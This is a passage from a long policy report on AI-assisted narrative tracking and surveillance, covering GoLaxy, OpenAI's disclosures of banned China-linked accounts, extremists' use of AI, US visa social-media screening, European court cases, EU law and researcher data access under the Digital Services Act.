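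The evidence is therefore strongest for the monitoring and weakest for the automated posting. GoLaxy had sold monitoring for more than a decade, and the weekly report on Taiwan looks like a finished product. Its scale is plausible too, since Schneider and colleagues later processed about twice as many posts. It is still difficult to build accounts that people trust and platforms don't remove.

### Where DeepSeek comes in

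Several news reports linked GoLaxy to DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight language models. Axios' *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era* (2025) reported that GoLaxy had used DeepSeek's reasoning model, among other tools, to create synthetic personas. The New York Times made the more limited claim that GoLaxy's public platform had begun using DeepSeek, based on the company's website. Goldstein told Thomson, a technology journalist, that some of the leaked documents also mention DeepSeek.

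DeepSeek released its R1 reasoning model in January 2025. GoLaxy's weekly report on Taiwan came out more than a year before that, and its work on Hong Kong was earlier still, so GoLaxy must have tracked those narratives without R1, using older software, other models or people. The case shows that a propagandist would want narrative tracking, but it is much weaker evidence of what today's language models add.

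Language models probably help most with work in foreign languages. Ohlberg notes that companies like GoLaxy have plenty of staff for campaigns inside China but few with the language skills to run them abroad. GoLaxy and other companies already claim that DeepSeek has made their monitoring more effective, but they have a commercial interest in saying so.

In Defense One's *Documents detail China's AI-powered propaganda push* (2025), Max Lesser, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, says he thinks GoLaxy's operation went further than earlier ones, but that it "remains unclear" whether AI increases the impact of influence operations.

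### An industry, not one company

Ohlberg found that GoLaxy is typical of a large and competitive Chinese industry, so sanctions or a single investigation may not deal with much of the problem. Some of the companies trade on the stock market, many are linked to state media, and others, like GoLaxy, came out of research institutes. Another supplier, Beijing TRS, lists the Ministry of State Security among its customers and sells a system for managing online commenters.

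Most of the work is domestic, but Chinese authorities also want to follow Western platforms because scandals can begin abroad. Ohlberg found that even small cities with little international exposure increasingly ask suppliers to monitor Western social media and be able to control thousands of fake accounts there. A supplier that can do this for one city has most of what it needs to serve a customer with larger ambitions.

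Tools from this domestic market may work poorly elsewhere. In China, the authorities can delete critical posts as well as flood the discussion with their own comments, but they usually can't delete posts from foreign platforms. Fake accounts abroad also have to persuade people who don't share their Chinese operators' assumptions. Ohlberg warns against either exaggerating or underestimating the industry's influence, and notes that even crude networks can silence critics by mass-reporting their posts or flooding a discussion at a sensitive moment.

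Russia has used contractors too. The Social Design Agency, a Moscow company involved in the Doppelgänger campaign, kept lists of people to follow online, according to internal files that the US Justice Department described in a court filing in September 2024. One list had more than 2,800 influencers in 81 countries. Another had more than 1,900 "anti-influencers", whose posts went against Russian aims. The lists show whom the agency was watching, but not whether watching them improved its messages.

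### What OpenAI saw in its own accounts

Leaked documents show what a company promised or planned, but an AI company can see what people actually asked its models to do. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, that the company banned.

OpenAI called one of them "Tech and Tariffs". Its operators asked for short comments and cartoons criticising US tariffs and technology policy, and specified that the cartoons should show Donald Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also asked for bulk comments on other subjects, including attacks on Chinese dissidents and the antisemitic claim that "Jewish capital manipulates public opinion". One user described the accounts they ran as a "water army", a Chinese term for accounts that flood a discussion.

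The same group asked ChatGPT to propose an AI system for monitoring public opinion. The system was supposed to collect "harmful" information from "key persons" on social media, store logs, download videos for large-scale analysis of their meaning, and send risk warnings. ChatGPT wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not suggest ways to collect the data for surveillance.

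The same group of accounts tried to use a language model both for propaganda and to design a monitoring tool. But the proposed tool was meant to spot troublesome people, which is closer to police surveillance than to audience research. The operators also asked for assessments of the risks from protests, petitioners and crowds in Shanghai, and the wording of their requests suggested a link to China's public security system. OpenAI couldn't establish which institution they belonged to, and it reported no sign that they had built the tool or used monitoring to choose their comments.

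The second group, "Data Center Bandwagon", came closer to studying an audience. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They posed as Americans in posts saying that data centres were raising household electricity bills. They also used ChatGPT to write and edit reports on their work. One report set out a Facebook strategy that combined ordinary posts with paid adverts and repeated tests of topics, formats and audiences.

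Such tests could teach a propagandist which messages get a response, much as political campaigns learn from testing their adverts. But the strategy relied on Facebook's own tools, so the operators didn't need a separate narrative-tracking system. OpenAI doesn't report whether the operators ran the tests as planned or what they learned from them.

Neither campaign got much attention from real people. OpenAI put "Tech and Tariffs" in the lowest category of a scale for influence operations, because the posts stayed on one platform and didn't spread beyond the operators' own network. OpenAI had a stake in the subject, since accounts connected to "Tech and Tariffs" spread false claims that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. That could affect which cases it publicises, but a company trying to exaggerate the threat probably wouldn't stress that the posts had almost no reach.

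OpenAI can't see what people do with other companies' models. In February 2026 it reported that China's "cyber special operations", a programme of covert online campaigns, emphasised Chinese open-weight models that operators run on their own computers. AI companies may therefore be least likely to catch the most capable operators.

### What is known about violent extremists

There is strong evidence that violent extremists use AI to generate content. In October 2026, Stuart Macdonald and Allysa Czerwinsky published a report with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which works against terrorist content online. They compared how Salafi-jihadists, the extreme right, violent misogynists and networks devoted to nihilistic violence use AI. VOX-Pol's *Responding to AI Misuse by Violent Extremist and Nihilistic Actors* (2026) presents their findings on images and video.

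All four kinds of extremist use AI to make and edit images and video, but for different purposes. Salafi-jihadists mostly avoid gore, which could trigger moderation, and human faces, which their religious rules forbid. They favour images that have meaning for followers, such as lions and horses. Some use interior design software to create pictures of luxurious rooms with a propaganda video playing on the television. The extreme right uses more memes, including "cute" pictures of the Christchurch mosque attacker riding a child's pink bicycle. Some of the images the researchers saw had thousands of engagements on platforms such as TikTok.

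These extremists clearly know their audiences. Lions mean something to supporters of Islamic State, and an absurd joke suits people who already share far-right memes. But members of a movement already know what their audience likes, so the images aren't evidence that anyone used software to find out. In the second part of the series, Czerwinsky and Macdonald (2026) use these differences to argue that developers should test their models against specific kinds of extremist rather than one general category.

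The Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), which publishes short studies of extremists online, reports a similar pattern. Neves (2026), in *Innovation in AI-Enabled Harms*, lists translation, propaganda and, most recently, attack planning as the main uses of AI among extremists. Extremists also share more advice about AI than they used to. Islamic State's branch in Khorasan, a region centred on Afghanistan, suggested AI tools to its supporters in June 2025, and some jihadist Telegram channels now specialise in teaching people about AI. Even so, extremists remain well behind cybercriminals in their use of AI.

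Neves did find tools that analyse people. In March 2026, someone on a hacking forum advertised an automated calling system that ranks the people it calls by how likely they are to fall for a scam. A Telegram channel in the Com, a loose network of criminals and violent young people, promoted an AI assistant that searches databases for "victims". Another tool was advertised in nihilistic extremist channels as able to find and expose people's personal details within seconds.

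These tools find individuals to cheat, threaten or extort, but they don't show which storyline is gaining support or which audience might accept it. Neves suggests that extremists could adapt tools like the calling system for recruitment and propaganda. That seems plausible, since ranking people by how easily a caller can manipulate them would help a recruiter as well as a fraudster. But Neves gives no example of extremists using such tools that way.

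### The Boko Haram interviews

The most detailed evidence about a single violent movement comes from north-east Nigeria. In summer 2025 and early 2026, the Cambridge researcher Antonia Juelich conducted 57 face-to-face interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement that has split into rival factions, one of them linked to Islamic State. Juelich reports in *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026) that the movement began using AI years ago.

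Former fighters described using AI for propaganda, among other purposes, according to Chow (2026) in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*. Both main factions used AI for help with weapons, tactical planning and operational security, and to review missions afterwards, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. They used ChatGPT, Grok and DeepSeek, and had specialised units and internal training for this work, according to ADF Magazine's report on the study. Foreign operatives taught members to use chatbots on laptops equipped to hide their activity.

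Juelich's findings undermine the common view that jihadists have been slow to adopt AI and use it mainly for propaganda, but they don't show Boko Haram using AI to analyse audiences. The closest use is the review of missions, where members learned from the results of attacks rather than messages. Still, an organisation with trained AI units and a habit of reviewing its work could apply both to propaganda without much difficulty.

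The interviews are also limited evidence on this point. Former fighters know how their units planned attacks, but they may know little about the people who wrote the propaganda. Some may exaggerate what the group could do, or play down their own part. A study of a group's former media workers would better test whether it uses AI to choose its messages.

There is therefore very little evidence that violent extremists track narratives with AI. The lack of known cases is mildly reassuring, because researchers have looked closely at how extremists use AI and found many other uses.

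This is only mildly reassuring because audience research is much easier to hide than propaganda. Researchers can find an AI-generated poster because its maker wants people to see it. A group that sorts public posts on its own computer with an open-weight model doesn't have to publish anything or ask a company for access. The public learned about GoLaxy's reports because an insider leaked them, and about the two ChatGPT campaigns because their operators used a service that OpenAI could inspect. An extremist group that avoided leaks and used no service a company could inspect could have been tracking narratives for some time without outsiders knowing.

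## What happens when a government decides who counts as extremist?

Whoever writes a narrative-tracking tool's definition of extremism decides whom the tool finds. In the German pipeline, the definition was a written instruction, so an official could rewrite it, run the same software over the same posts and get a different list of people. A propagandist can only try to persuade the people on such a list, but a government can refuse them a visa, open police files on them or stop them at an airport.

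### Monitoring plans from China

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a ChatGPT user, possibly in China, who wanted help with project plans and promotional material for a social media "probe". The user claimed the probe could scan X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The work was supposedly for a government client.

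With a specification that broad, the client's definition of extremism hardly matters. Someone who has never posted anything hostile would match the search by writing about a religious festival. The results would mix violent people with believers, members of minorities and critics of the government, and the client could still call it a search for extremists.

A second user, probably connected to a government body, asked for help with a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people from Xinjiang in western China, where a 2017 regional regulation counts face veils and irregular beards among the signs of extremism. The proposed system would compare transport bookings with police records and give early warning when people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk were travelling. The proposal did not define that category. The system would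 use bookings instead of posts, so it isn't narrative tracking, but a similar system could use a list of names from a tracking tool.

OpenAI banned both users. Neither had asked ChatGPT to do any monitoring, and OpenAI couldn't confirm that a Chinese government body had used either tool. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) adds that such requests seem to have come from individuals, not from institutions adopting ChatGPT. The cases are therefore good evidence of what some people wanted to build or sell, but not of what the Chinese state runs.

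An earlier case went further because the users had code. OpenAI's *Operation "Peer Review"* (2025) describes a group of accounts, probably from China, that wrote sales pitches for a "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant". According to the pitches, the tool read posts and comments on X, Facebook, YouTube, Instagram, Telegram and Reddit, looking especially for calls to attend demonstrations about human rights in China. The users had ChatGPT proofread claims that the findings had gone to Chinese embassies and to intelligence agents monitoring protests in the United States, Germany and the United Kingdom. They also had ChatGPT translate screenshots of announcements for Uyghur rights protests in Western cities.

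OpenAI couldn't verify the claims, but the code is stronger evidence that someone was building the tool than the pitches are. One user asked ChatGPT to debug the code, which most often named Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, as the model for the analysis. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reported that OpenAI banned the accounts under its rules against communications surveillance and unauthorised monitoring of individuals. The banned users lost ChatGPT as a coding assistant, but they could still run the Llama model without OpenAI's permission.

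### Screening visa holders in the United States

Democratic governments screen posts as well. In March 2025, the US State Department launched "Catch and Revoke" to cancel the visas of students it considered "pro-Hamas", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Unions challenge alleged government surveillance program targeting noncitizens*. A month later, the data company Palantir received $30 million to build ImmigrationOS, a surveillance platform for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE).

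In October 2025, three trade unions with many foreign members at universities sued to stop the screening. Much of the public detail comes from the United Auto Workers' *Supplemented Amended Complaint* (2026), which is one side's account but cites government cables, official announcements and testimony from immigration officials.

The unions describe how a post can lead to a deportation. Analysts at the Department of Homeland Security search what noncitizens have written online and send some findings to the State Department, which also runs its own searches. The State Department can then revoke a person's visa or find that their presence might have "potentially serious adverse foreign policy consequences". Either step allows immigration agents to arrest the person and start deportation proceedings. Both powers come from the Immigration and Nationality Act, and neither requires a criminal conviction.

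The government has widened the screening. In May 2025 it tried out stricter social media checks on visa applicants connected with Harvard. In June it extended them to everyone applying for a student or exchange visa, and in December to skilled workers applying for H-1B visas. In August 2025, officials said they were reviewing all 55 million people who hold US visas. If software wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000 of them, it would wrongly flag 55,000 people.

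The role of AI is less well documented than the screening itself. Axios reported in March 2025 that "Catch and Revoke" would include AI-assisted reviews of tens of thousands of student visa holders' accounts. ICE justified buying one company's tools by arguing in a purchasing document that they could find patterns and link people in ways that manual searches could not. Neither source shows what instructions the software follows or how often it is wrong.

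Those instructions matter a great deal, because the unions say the government is looking for a very wide range of views. Their list, which they compiled from orders, official statements and testimony, includes "hostile attitudes" towards American culture or institutions, "hateful ideology", making light of the murder of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk, and criticism of the Trump administration. They also say the government intends to treat calls for an arms embargo on Israel as support for terrorism. The table compares this list with Berger's definition of extremism and the UK government's, using four invented posts:

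| Post | Berger's definition | UK government's definition | The unions' list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put everyone of that faith on a plane | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Scrap elections and let the army rule by force | Probably not | Yes | Probably |
| Stop selling weapons to Israel | No | No | Yes |
| This president is a disgrace | No | No | Yes |

Software that applied these definitions perfectly would flag one author under Berger's, two under the UK government's and probably all four under the unions' list. A more accurate model wouldn't help the author of the last post, because the tool would already be applying the definition correctly.

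The unions also cite a September 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism, which is not limited to foreigners. It lists "anti-Americanism, anti-capitalism, and anti-Christianity" among the beliefs behind political violence, along with "extremism on migration, race, and gender". The memorandum is about violence and doesn't make these beliefs a crime. But violent people are rare, so an agency that searched for the beliefs would mostly find people who have never hurt anyone.

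Officials defend the screening of foreigners as a reasonable condition of a visa. Kristi Noem, then secretary of homeland security, wrote in March 2025 that living and studying in the United States is a privilege that people who advocate violence and terrorism should lose. Joseph Edlow, the director of the agency that handles green cards, has said the agency needs to know when applicants' online speech becomes hateful. Few people would object to refusing a visa to someone who calls for bombings, but people disagree about how far beyond such cases the government may go.

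The government asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that the unions lacked standing, meaning they had suffered no injury of their own that a court could remedy. The unions say they were injured because frightened members deleted posts, gave up leadership roles and stayed away from union events. On 1 October 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein ruled that the unions had standing, according to the court record in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's entry, *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*.

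In *Our Lawsuit Against the Trump Administration's Social Media Surveillance Moves Forward*, Femia (2026), a member of the unions' legal team, calls the decision a win for free speech. The decision is narrower than that suggests. It lets the case continue, but by mid-November the court had neither ruled on whether the screening was lawful nor ordered the government to stop it.

In September 2025, after a trial at which immigration officials testified, a federal judge in Massachusetts ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech.

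The administration has also used visa policy against people who study harmful content. *Judge Halts Visa Denials Tied to Social Media Work* (Biz Legal Services, 2026) reports that, under a policy Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced in May 2025, consular officers were to search applicants' CVs and public profiles for work in content moderation, fact-checking or disinformation research. The State Department presented this as a measure against censorship.

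In July 2026, a federal judge temporarily blocked the State Department policy. Law360's *DC Judge Stays State Dept. 'Censorship' Policy* reports that the judge thought a coalition of researchers was likely to prove that the policy unlawfully targeted people for their views and their work. A government could therefore end up screening for people who track extremist narratives. Many of these researchers are foreign, so the policy also threatened one of the few groups with the skills to check a government's own tools for errors.

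### Two European cases

European governments have had similar trouble with the word "extremism", though two of the clearest cases began before today's language models. British police kept a database on "domestic extremism" that included John Catt, a peace campaigner who went to protests against an arms factory in Brighton. Some other protesters committed crimes, but Catt had no convictions. The police recorded his presence at many demonstrations, including some organised by trade unions.

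In *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that keeping these records violated Catt's right to a private life. The judges accepted that the police had good reason to collect information about the protests, but not that they needed to keep records of a peaceful man's political activity with no firm time limit. They were also troubled by how loosely the police defined domestic extremism. Catt asked the police to delete the records in 2010 and was in his nineties when he won.

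In 2021, the newspaper NRC revealed that staff of the Dutch national counter-terrorism coordinator had used fake social media accounts to follow activists, religious leaders and politicians. The coordinator's role was to advise and coordinate other agencies, and it had no clear legal power to collect this kind of information about individuals. The government responded by drafting a law to grant that power. A government caught exceeding its powers can stop the practice or expand the powers by law, and such a law may still include useful limits.

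With a language model, the same staff at the Dutch office could have followed far more people, though not necessarily the right ones. A study for WODC, the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, concludes that automated tools alone are poor at capturing the context of implicit extremist content.

### Do prevention powers drift?

Cases like these fit Millar's warning that governments turn powers of prevention against other targets. Millar supports using AI to prevent violent extremism, but argues that mass surveillance is never neutral, even when it is meant to help people rather than prosecute them. Millar adds that few existing frameworks provide the human rights safeguards, democratic oversight and accountability that this use of AI needs.

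Millar gives no specific cases of such drift, but Catt's is one, and the British police unit's designation of Extinction Rebellion as extreme is another. In a 2025 paper quoted by Just Security, the UN's special rapporteur on counter-terrorism and human rights similarly blamed new counter-terrorism technologies for abuses against journalists, human rights defenders and political opponents, and found "good reason to expect the same from AI". In a 2026 statement, the special rapporteur and other UN experts said that governments' use of surveillance tools was having a "chilling effect" on dissent, according to Digital Watch's *UN experts warn of growing risks from digital surveillance and AI misuse*.

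Language models probably make it easier for a government to widen its definition of extremism. A police force that wanted to watch a new movement used to need officers who could learn its slang and read its posts. With a tracking tool, someone can change the instruction and have results the same day. If the force has stored old posts, it can also search them using a definition that didn't exist when people wrote them. A student who criticises a war online today can't know whether a future government will consider the post extremist.

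Millar suggests that software might flag conversations showing grievance, isolation and a search for belonging, so that prevention workers can step in before anyone turns to violence. Most people who feel this way are not dangerous, but a government could use the same software to keep a list of them for years and describe it as an offer of help.

Those who defend monitoring point out that people chose to make these posts public, and that some attackers have announced their plans online. The attacker who killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 posted a manifesto shortly beforehand. No police force can read everything by hand, and extremists write in many languages. *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), gives the example of a tool that summarises and translates violent extremist content from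 several platforms, which could help practitioners notice new narratives they would struggle to find manually. UNICRI, the UN's crime and justice research institute, also sees promise in using open-source intelligence, which is drawn from public information, to detect emerging threats.

One view is that the way to prevent abuse is to write good laws. A law could define extremism narrowly, require evidence of a threat before officials look up a name, set a date for deleting the data and let a court check all of this. Some critics of government programmes want similar safeguards. Access Now, a digital rights group, warns that vague definitions of extremism can lead to human rights violations, and argues that any programme needs clear legal provisions and an independent legal system with proper oversight.

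There is a strong case for monitoring narratives and a weaker one for monitoring people. Police can learn that threats against a hostel are rising without keeping the names of everyone who complained about it. When someone makes a threat, police need a name, but they can look up that person alone. The judges in Catt's case made a similar distinction when they accepted the collection of information about the protests but not the lasting record of one peaceful protester.

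Catt won, and defenders can also cite his case as a sign that law can restrain the police. But it took him more than eight years, and most people on such a list never find out they are on it. The researchers' case moved faster because the State Department had announced its policy, but the policy was still 14 months old when the judge blocked it. People who had deleted posts or turned down jobs in that time had already lost those chances to speak or work.

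Nobody knows how often prevention powers expand beyond their original purpose. Known cases can exaggerate the risk, because abuses lead to news coverage and court cases while police units that respect their limits attract no attention, but they also leave out abuses that stayed secret. The damage this does depends on who can object. In the United States the unions could sue, and in the Netherlands a newspaper exposed the fake accounts. The three Chinese plans became public only because their authors used an American company's chatbot.

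### What the law requires

The European Union has the most detailed rules. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned the use of AI to predict whether someone will commit a crime if the prediction is based solely on profiling (the automated assessment of a person's characteristics) or on personality traits. The ban does not stop police from using AI to support a human assessment that already rests on verifiable facts linked to a crime.

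This ban would cover a system that scored people as future terrorists from their posts alone. It probably wouldn't cover a list of everyone who has repeated a certain storyline, because the list doesn't predict crime. The act also bans software that infers people's political opinions or religion from biometric data, such as their faces. It doesn't ban inferring these from what people write, which is much easier for a narrative tracker to do.

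The act classifies many other police and border systems as "high-risk" and allows them under certain conditions. These include systems that profile people during criminal investigations or assess the security risk posed by someone who wants to enter the EU. An authority has to assess such a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it, keep its logs and assign trained people to oversee it.

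The act's original text applied these duties from 2 August 2026 and gave public authorities until August 2030 to make older systems comply. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the first date to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing and migration. The act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for national security, so an intelligence service could run the same tracker as the police without any of these duties.

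Data protection law is older and in some ways stricter. The General Data Protection Regulation generally prohibits processing personal data that reveals someone's ethnicity, political opinions or religious beliefs. The EU's highest court ruled in 2022 that this covers data that reveals them only indirectly. A narrative label stored next to an account name would therefore probably be covered, even if nobody had written "Muslim" or "socialist" in the file.

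One exception covers information that the person has "manifestly made public", which might include a post on an open account. But the exception lifts only the special prohibition on sensitive data. The authority still needs a legal basis for using the data, and it generally can't reuse them for a purpose incompatible with the original one. The rule against incompatible reuse, called purpose limitation, is the EU's most direct protection against the drift that Millar describes, but a parliament can pass a law that permits the new purpose.

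A separate directive allows the police to process data on political opinions or religion only when strictly necessary and with appropriate safeguards. It also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of such data. The directive permits the use of information that people have manifestly made public, but only when that use is strictly necessary.

Suppose the official with the list of 900 accounts that repeated the asylum storyline works in an EU country. Opening a file on everyone on the list would probably break data protection law, because the official has no lawful reason to record who complained about the council. The AI Act might add little, since its rules on police profiling cover law enforcement and the official works for a ministry. A police officer with the same list could investigate the people who called for arson, but would have to show that keeping the other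 names was strictly necessary.

American law protects the people in the visa cases less. The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records that federal agencies may keep on how people exercise their First Amendment rights, but it has an exception for law enforcement and covers only citizens and permanent residents. Lawyers for foreign students and workers on temporary visas therefore have to rely on the Constitution and on general rules about how agencies make decisions.

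The United Nations has published guidance for countries that have no such laws or want to go beyond them. The UN Office of Counter-Terrorism's *PVE Day* announced the launch of the office's practice guide on AI and the prevention of violent extremism on 12 February 2026. The guide includes a template for assessing the risks of an AI system and a checklist on human rights and ethics.

Small Wars Journal's *AI and PCVE* (2026) reports that the guide calls for continuous human oversight, audits, and a documented risk assessment before an organisation starts using a system. The guide also covers "mission creep", the gradual extension of a system to new purposes. Its recommended uses include large-scale monitoring of open sources, trend analysis and testing narratives.

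In the guide's survey of 120 practitioners from 45 countries, fewer than a quarter said they used AI, but most were interested in using it in future. Organisations that have not yet bought a tool could still act on these recommendations early, by settling on a definition, a deletion date and an outside auditor before they hold any data that could be misused.

The guide is voluntary, however, and aimed at practitioners (GNET, 2026). A risk assessment template will help agencies that want to avoid abuse, but an agency that wants a list of critics can ignore it. Human rights treaties bind the states that have joined them, but how they apply to AI in counter-terrorism is still not clear enough, according to *Human Rights related to AI in Counterterrorism* (2026). Courts will probably have to work this out through individual complaints like Catt's.

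## Who should be given the data, the models and the code?

Surveillance laws limit what an agency may do with a tracking tool, but its developers first decide who else can have the data, models and code. They can publish everything, keep everything private, or offer vetted access, sharing only after checking an applicant's identity, purpose and safeguards. Researchers with similar material have made very different choices. There seems to be no public evidence that any of their access restrictions has prevented misuse, so the choice depends mostly on what someone could gain by misusing each item and how easily they could get it elsewhere.

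### Restricted, open and in-house

De Kock and colleagues collected every public post on Incels and Stormfront up to November 2024, along with its date, thread and user ID. The dataset covers about 114,000 accounts. They also trained a language model on the posts, which made it better at grading how radical a text is, on six levels from neutral to a call for action against others. They share the data and the models only with verified researchers who accept a memorandum of understanding requiring responsible use. The team was worried that other people might use them to generate toxic content, or for "unjust profiling or preemptive prosecution".

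Access to the dataset may need to be restricted even though anyone can read the posts on the forums. A visitor to Stormfront reads one thread at a time, while someone with the dataset can pull up everything an account has written over 23 years, including posts deleted after they were copied. The university's ethics board considered the project low-risk because the posts are public and the users are anonymous. But some users have probably revealed who they are somewhere in all that text, and the team acknowledges that it can't rule this out.

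Schneider and colleagues published the code for their German pipeline so that others could check and repeat the work, but they didn't offer the posts. In their ethics statement, they reject the conspiracy theories they quote but don't discuss what other people might do with the pipeline. They suggest that future research could find out "which individuals are particularly vulnerable" to manipulative content. Both prevention workers and recruiters could use that information.

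Withholding the code would have done little to prevent misuse. The pipeline combines public models with public methods, and the paper gives the main settings, so a competent programmer could rebuild it. The filtering prompt took expert work, but someone misusing the pipeline on different targets would have to write a new one anyway.

Other groups share neither data nor code. Pustet, Steffen and colleagues (2025), in *Civil Society in the Loop*, report that CeMAS and ISD, two organisations that monitor extremism in German-speaking countries, keep their Telegram tools in-house. Pustet's team wants civil society groups to have a shared alternative and is building one with democ. Users search Telegram channels and see each post with the classifier's label (conspiracy theory or not) and a confidence score. When they correct a label, the software stores the correction, which the developers can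 use to test and improve the classifier.

Free programs for collecting Telegram messages already exist, but most people without technical training can't use them. For small groups, sending posts to an outside company's model also raises privacy problems, and most of these groups lack the hardware to run a large model themselves. The team therefore recommends smaller models.

A finished tool also helps more misusers than code alone does. An intelligence agency can hire programmers, but a lone activist who can't program would gain a lot from a search page with labels. Each group would run its own copy of the software. That would keep its searches private, but it would also keep outsiders from noticing if a user started looking up critics or neighbours.

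### Vetted access in the European Union

The EU has the most detailed public rules for vetted access, but they cover platforms' data, not researchers' models or code. The rules arrived as other sources of data were closing. Twitter, now X, ended free data access for academics in 2023, and Meta closed its transparency tool CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*).

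Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, obliges the largest services to give researchers data. These are services that the European Commission has designated for having more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission designated Reddit, Roblox and ChatGPT in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They have until the end of December to comply (Telecompaper, *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*). Forums such as Incels and Stormfront are far too small to qualify.

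*Article 40 DSA* (2025), a guide from Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, explains two routes for researchers to get data from platforms. For public posts, researchers apply directly to the platform and don't need to belong to a university. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, and need it to study "systemic risks" such as the spread of illegal content or threats to elections.

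The other route gives access to data that the public can't see. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples: users' networks of relationships, records of what each person has seen and responded to, and the results of platforms' own experiments. Such data could show how many people saw a slogan and ignored it, which a collection of public posts can't. They are also more sensitive than posts, because they reveal what people read without commenting on it.

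The procedure for this second kind of data has five steps:

1. Researchers apply through an online portal, with a separate application for each platform. Anyone can apply, but only people affiliated with a research organisation can succeed. This can include a civil society group that does scientific research to support a public-interest mission.
2. They can submit the application to the regulator in their own country or in the country where the platform has its EU base. The regulator in the platform's country makes the decision either way.
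3. That regulator has 80 working days to refuse, with reasons, or to send the platform a "reasoned request" that specifies the data, the conditions and the dates of access. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
4. The platform has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it doesn't have the data, or that sharing them would seriously endanger its security or confidential information such as trade secrets. If it loses, it can ask for mediation at its own expense or go to court.
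5. The researchers receive the data or analyse them in a secure environment run by the platform or another company, which keeps a log of who used it. They can use the data only for the approved project, and can't share them with other researchers or with peer reviewers.

According to the law firm Matheson's *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, researchers are still monitored after they are given access to check that they keep to the terms, and they can lose it at any time.

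This is much stricter than a memorandum of understanding, but it is slow. If the regulator used its full 80 days and the platform took a dispute all the way through mediation, the researchers could wait more than seven months. That delay may be acceptable for a study of a past election, but it makes the process useless for a civil society group trying to answer a rumour that doubled in volume after a stabbing the week before.

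### How the first applications fared

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, give a frank account of a refusal. Their team of three, from two Dutch universities, wanted TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received the Irish regulator's refusal on 19 February 2026. They had failed five of the seven conditions:

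| What applicants must show | Where the team fell short |
|---|---|
| Affiliation with a research organisation | Supplied documents in a language the regulator doesn't officially use |
| Independence from commercial interests | Gave too little detail |
| Disclosure of funding | No problem reported |
| Ability to keep the data secure and confidential | Gave too little proof |
| Need for the data and for the period requested | Gave too little justification |
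| A purpose connected with systemic risks | No problem reported |
| Commitment to publish the results free of charge | Didn't explain well enough what they would publish, given data protection concerns |

Two of the three had taken part in an earlier pilot of the procedure, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the refusal. Goanta and Iamnitchi concluded that an application is a legal procedure, not a research proposal, and they advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. They admit that they applied too early, before the regulators had published much of their guidance. They also write that, as citizens, they would be disappointed if such sensitive data came without strict safeguards.

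National regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026), a set of notes on a conference talk by Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS, reports that they still hadn't approved any by mid-September. Much of the work falls on Ireland's regulator, which was responsible for 15 of the 25 designated services, according to Coimisiún na Meán's *Researcher Survey on Article 40 Data Access* (2025).

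The route to public posts matters more for narrative tracking, but platforms disagree about which data count as public, and their application processes vary widely. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking the Digital Services Act, partly because of how the platform handled researchers' requests for public data. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's compliance plan and gave it six months to carry it out, according to Executive Digest's *Plataforma X tem seis meses para cumprir exigências da UE* (2026).

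### Archives of terrorist material

Long before language models could sort terrorist propaganda, archivists had to decide who could access it. Jihadology, a website founded by the researcher Aaron Zelin, holds a very large collection of videos and statements by jihadist groups. Scholars relied on it, but there were concerns that jihadists were using it too.

In April 2019 Jihadology put its most sensitive material behind a login. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the system automatically accepts email addresses with certain endings, such as .edu, .gov or .mil. Anyone else has to write to the site and explain why they want access. Visitors without an account see only the title and date of a restricted item. The analysis pages stay open to everyone, according to Tech Against Terrorism (2019), the non-governmental organisation that built the system. GIFCT, the technology companies'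 counter-terrorism forum, sponsored the work (GIFCT, *Launching an updated version of Jihadology*, 2019).

An email address is weak evidence of why someone wants access. A university address shows that its holder belongs to the university, but an extremist can be a student. The list of approved addresses also assumes a particular kind of misuser. Admitting every government employee makes sense for propaganda videos, because a government has little use for them as propaganda. Applying the same rule to a list of accounts would automatically admit the people with the most power to harm those on the list.

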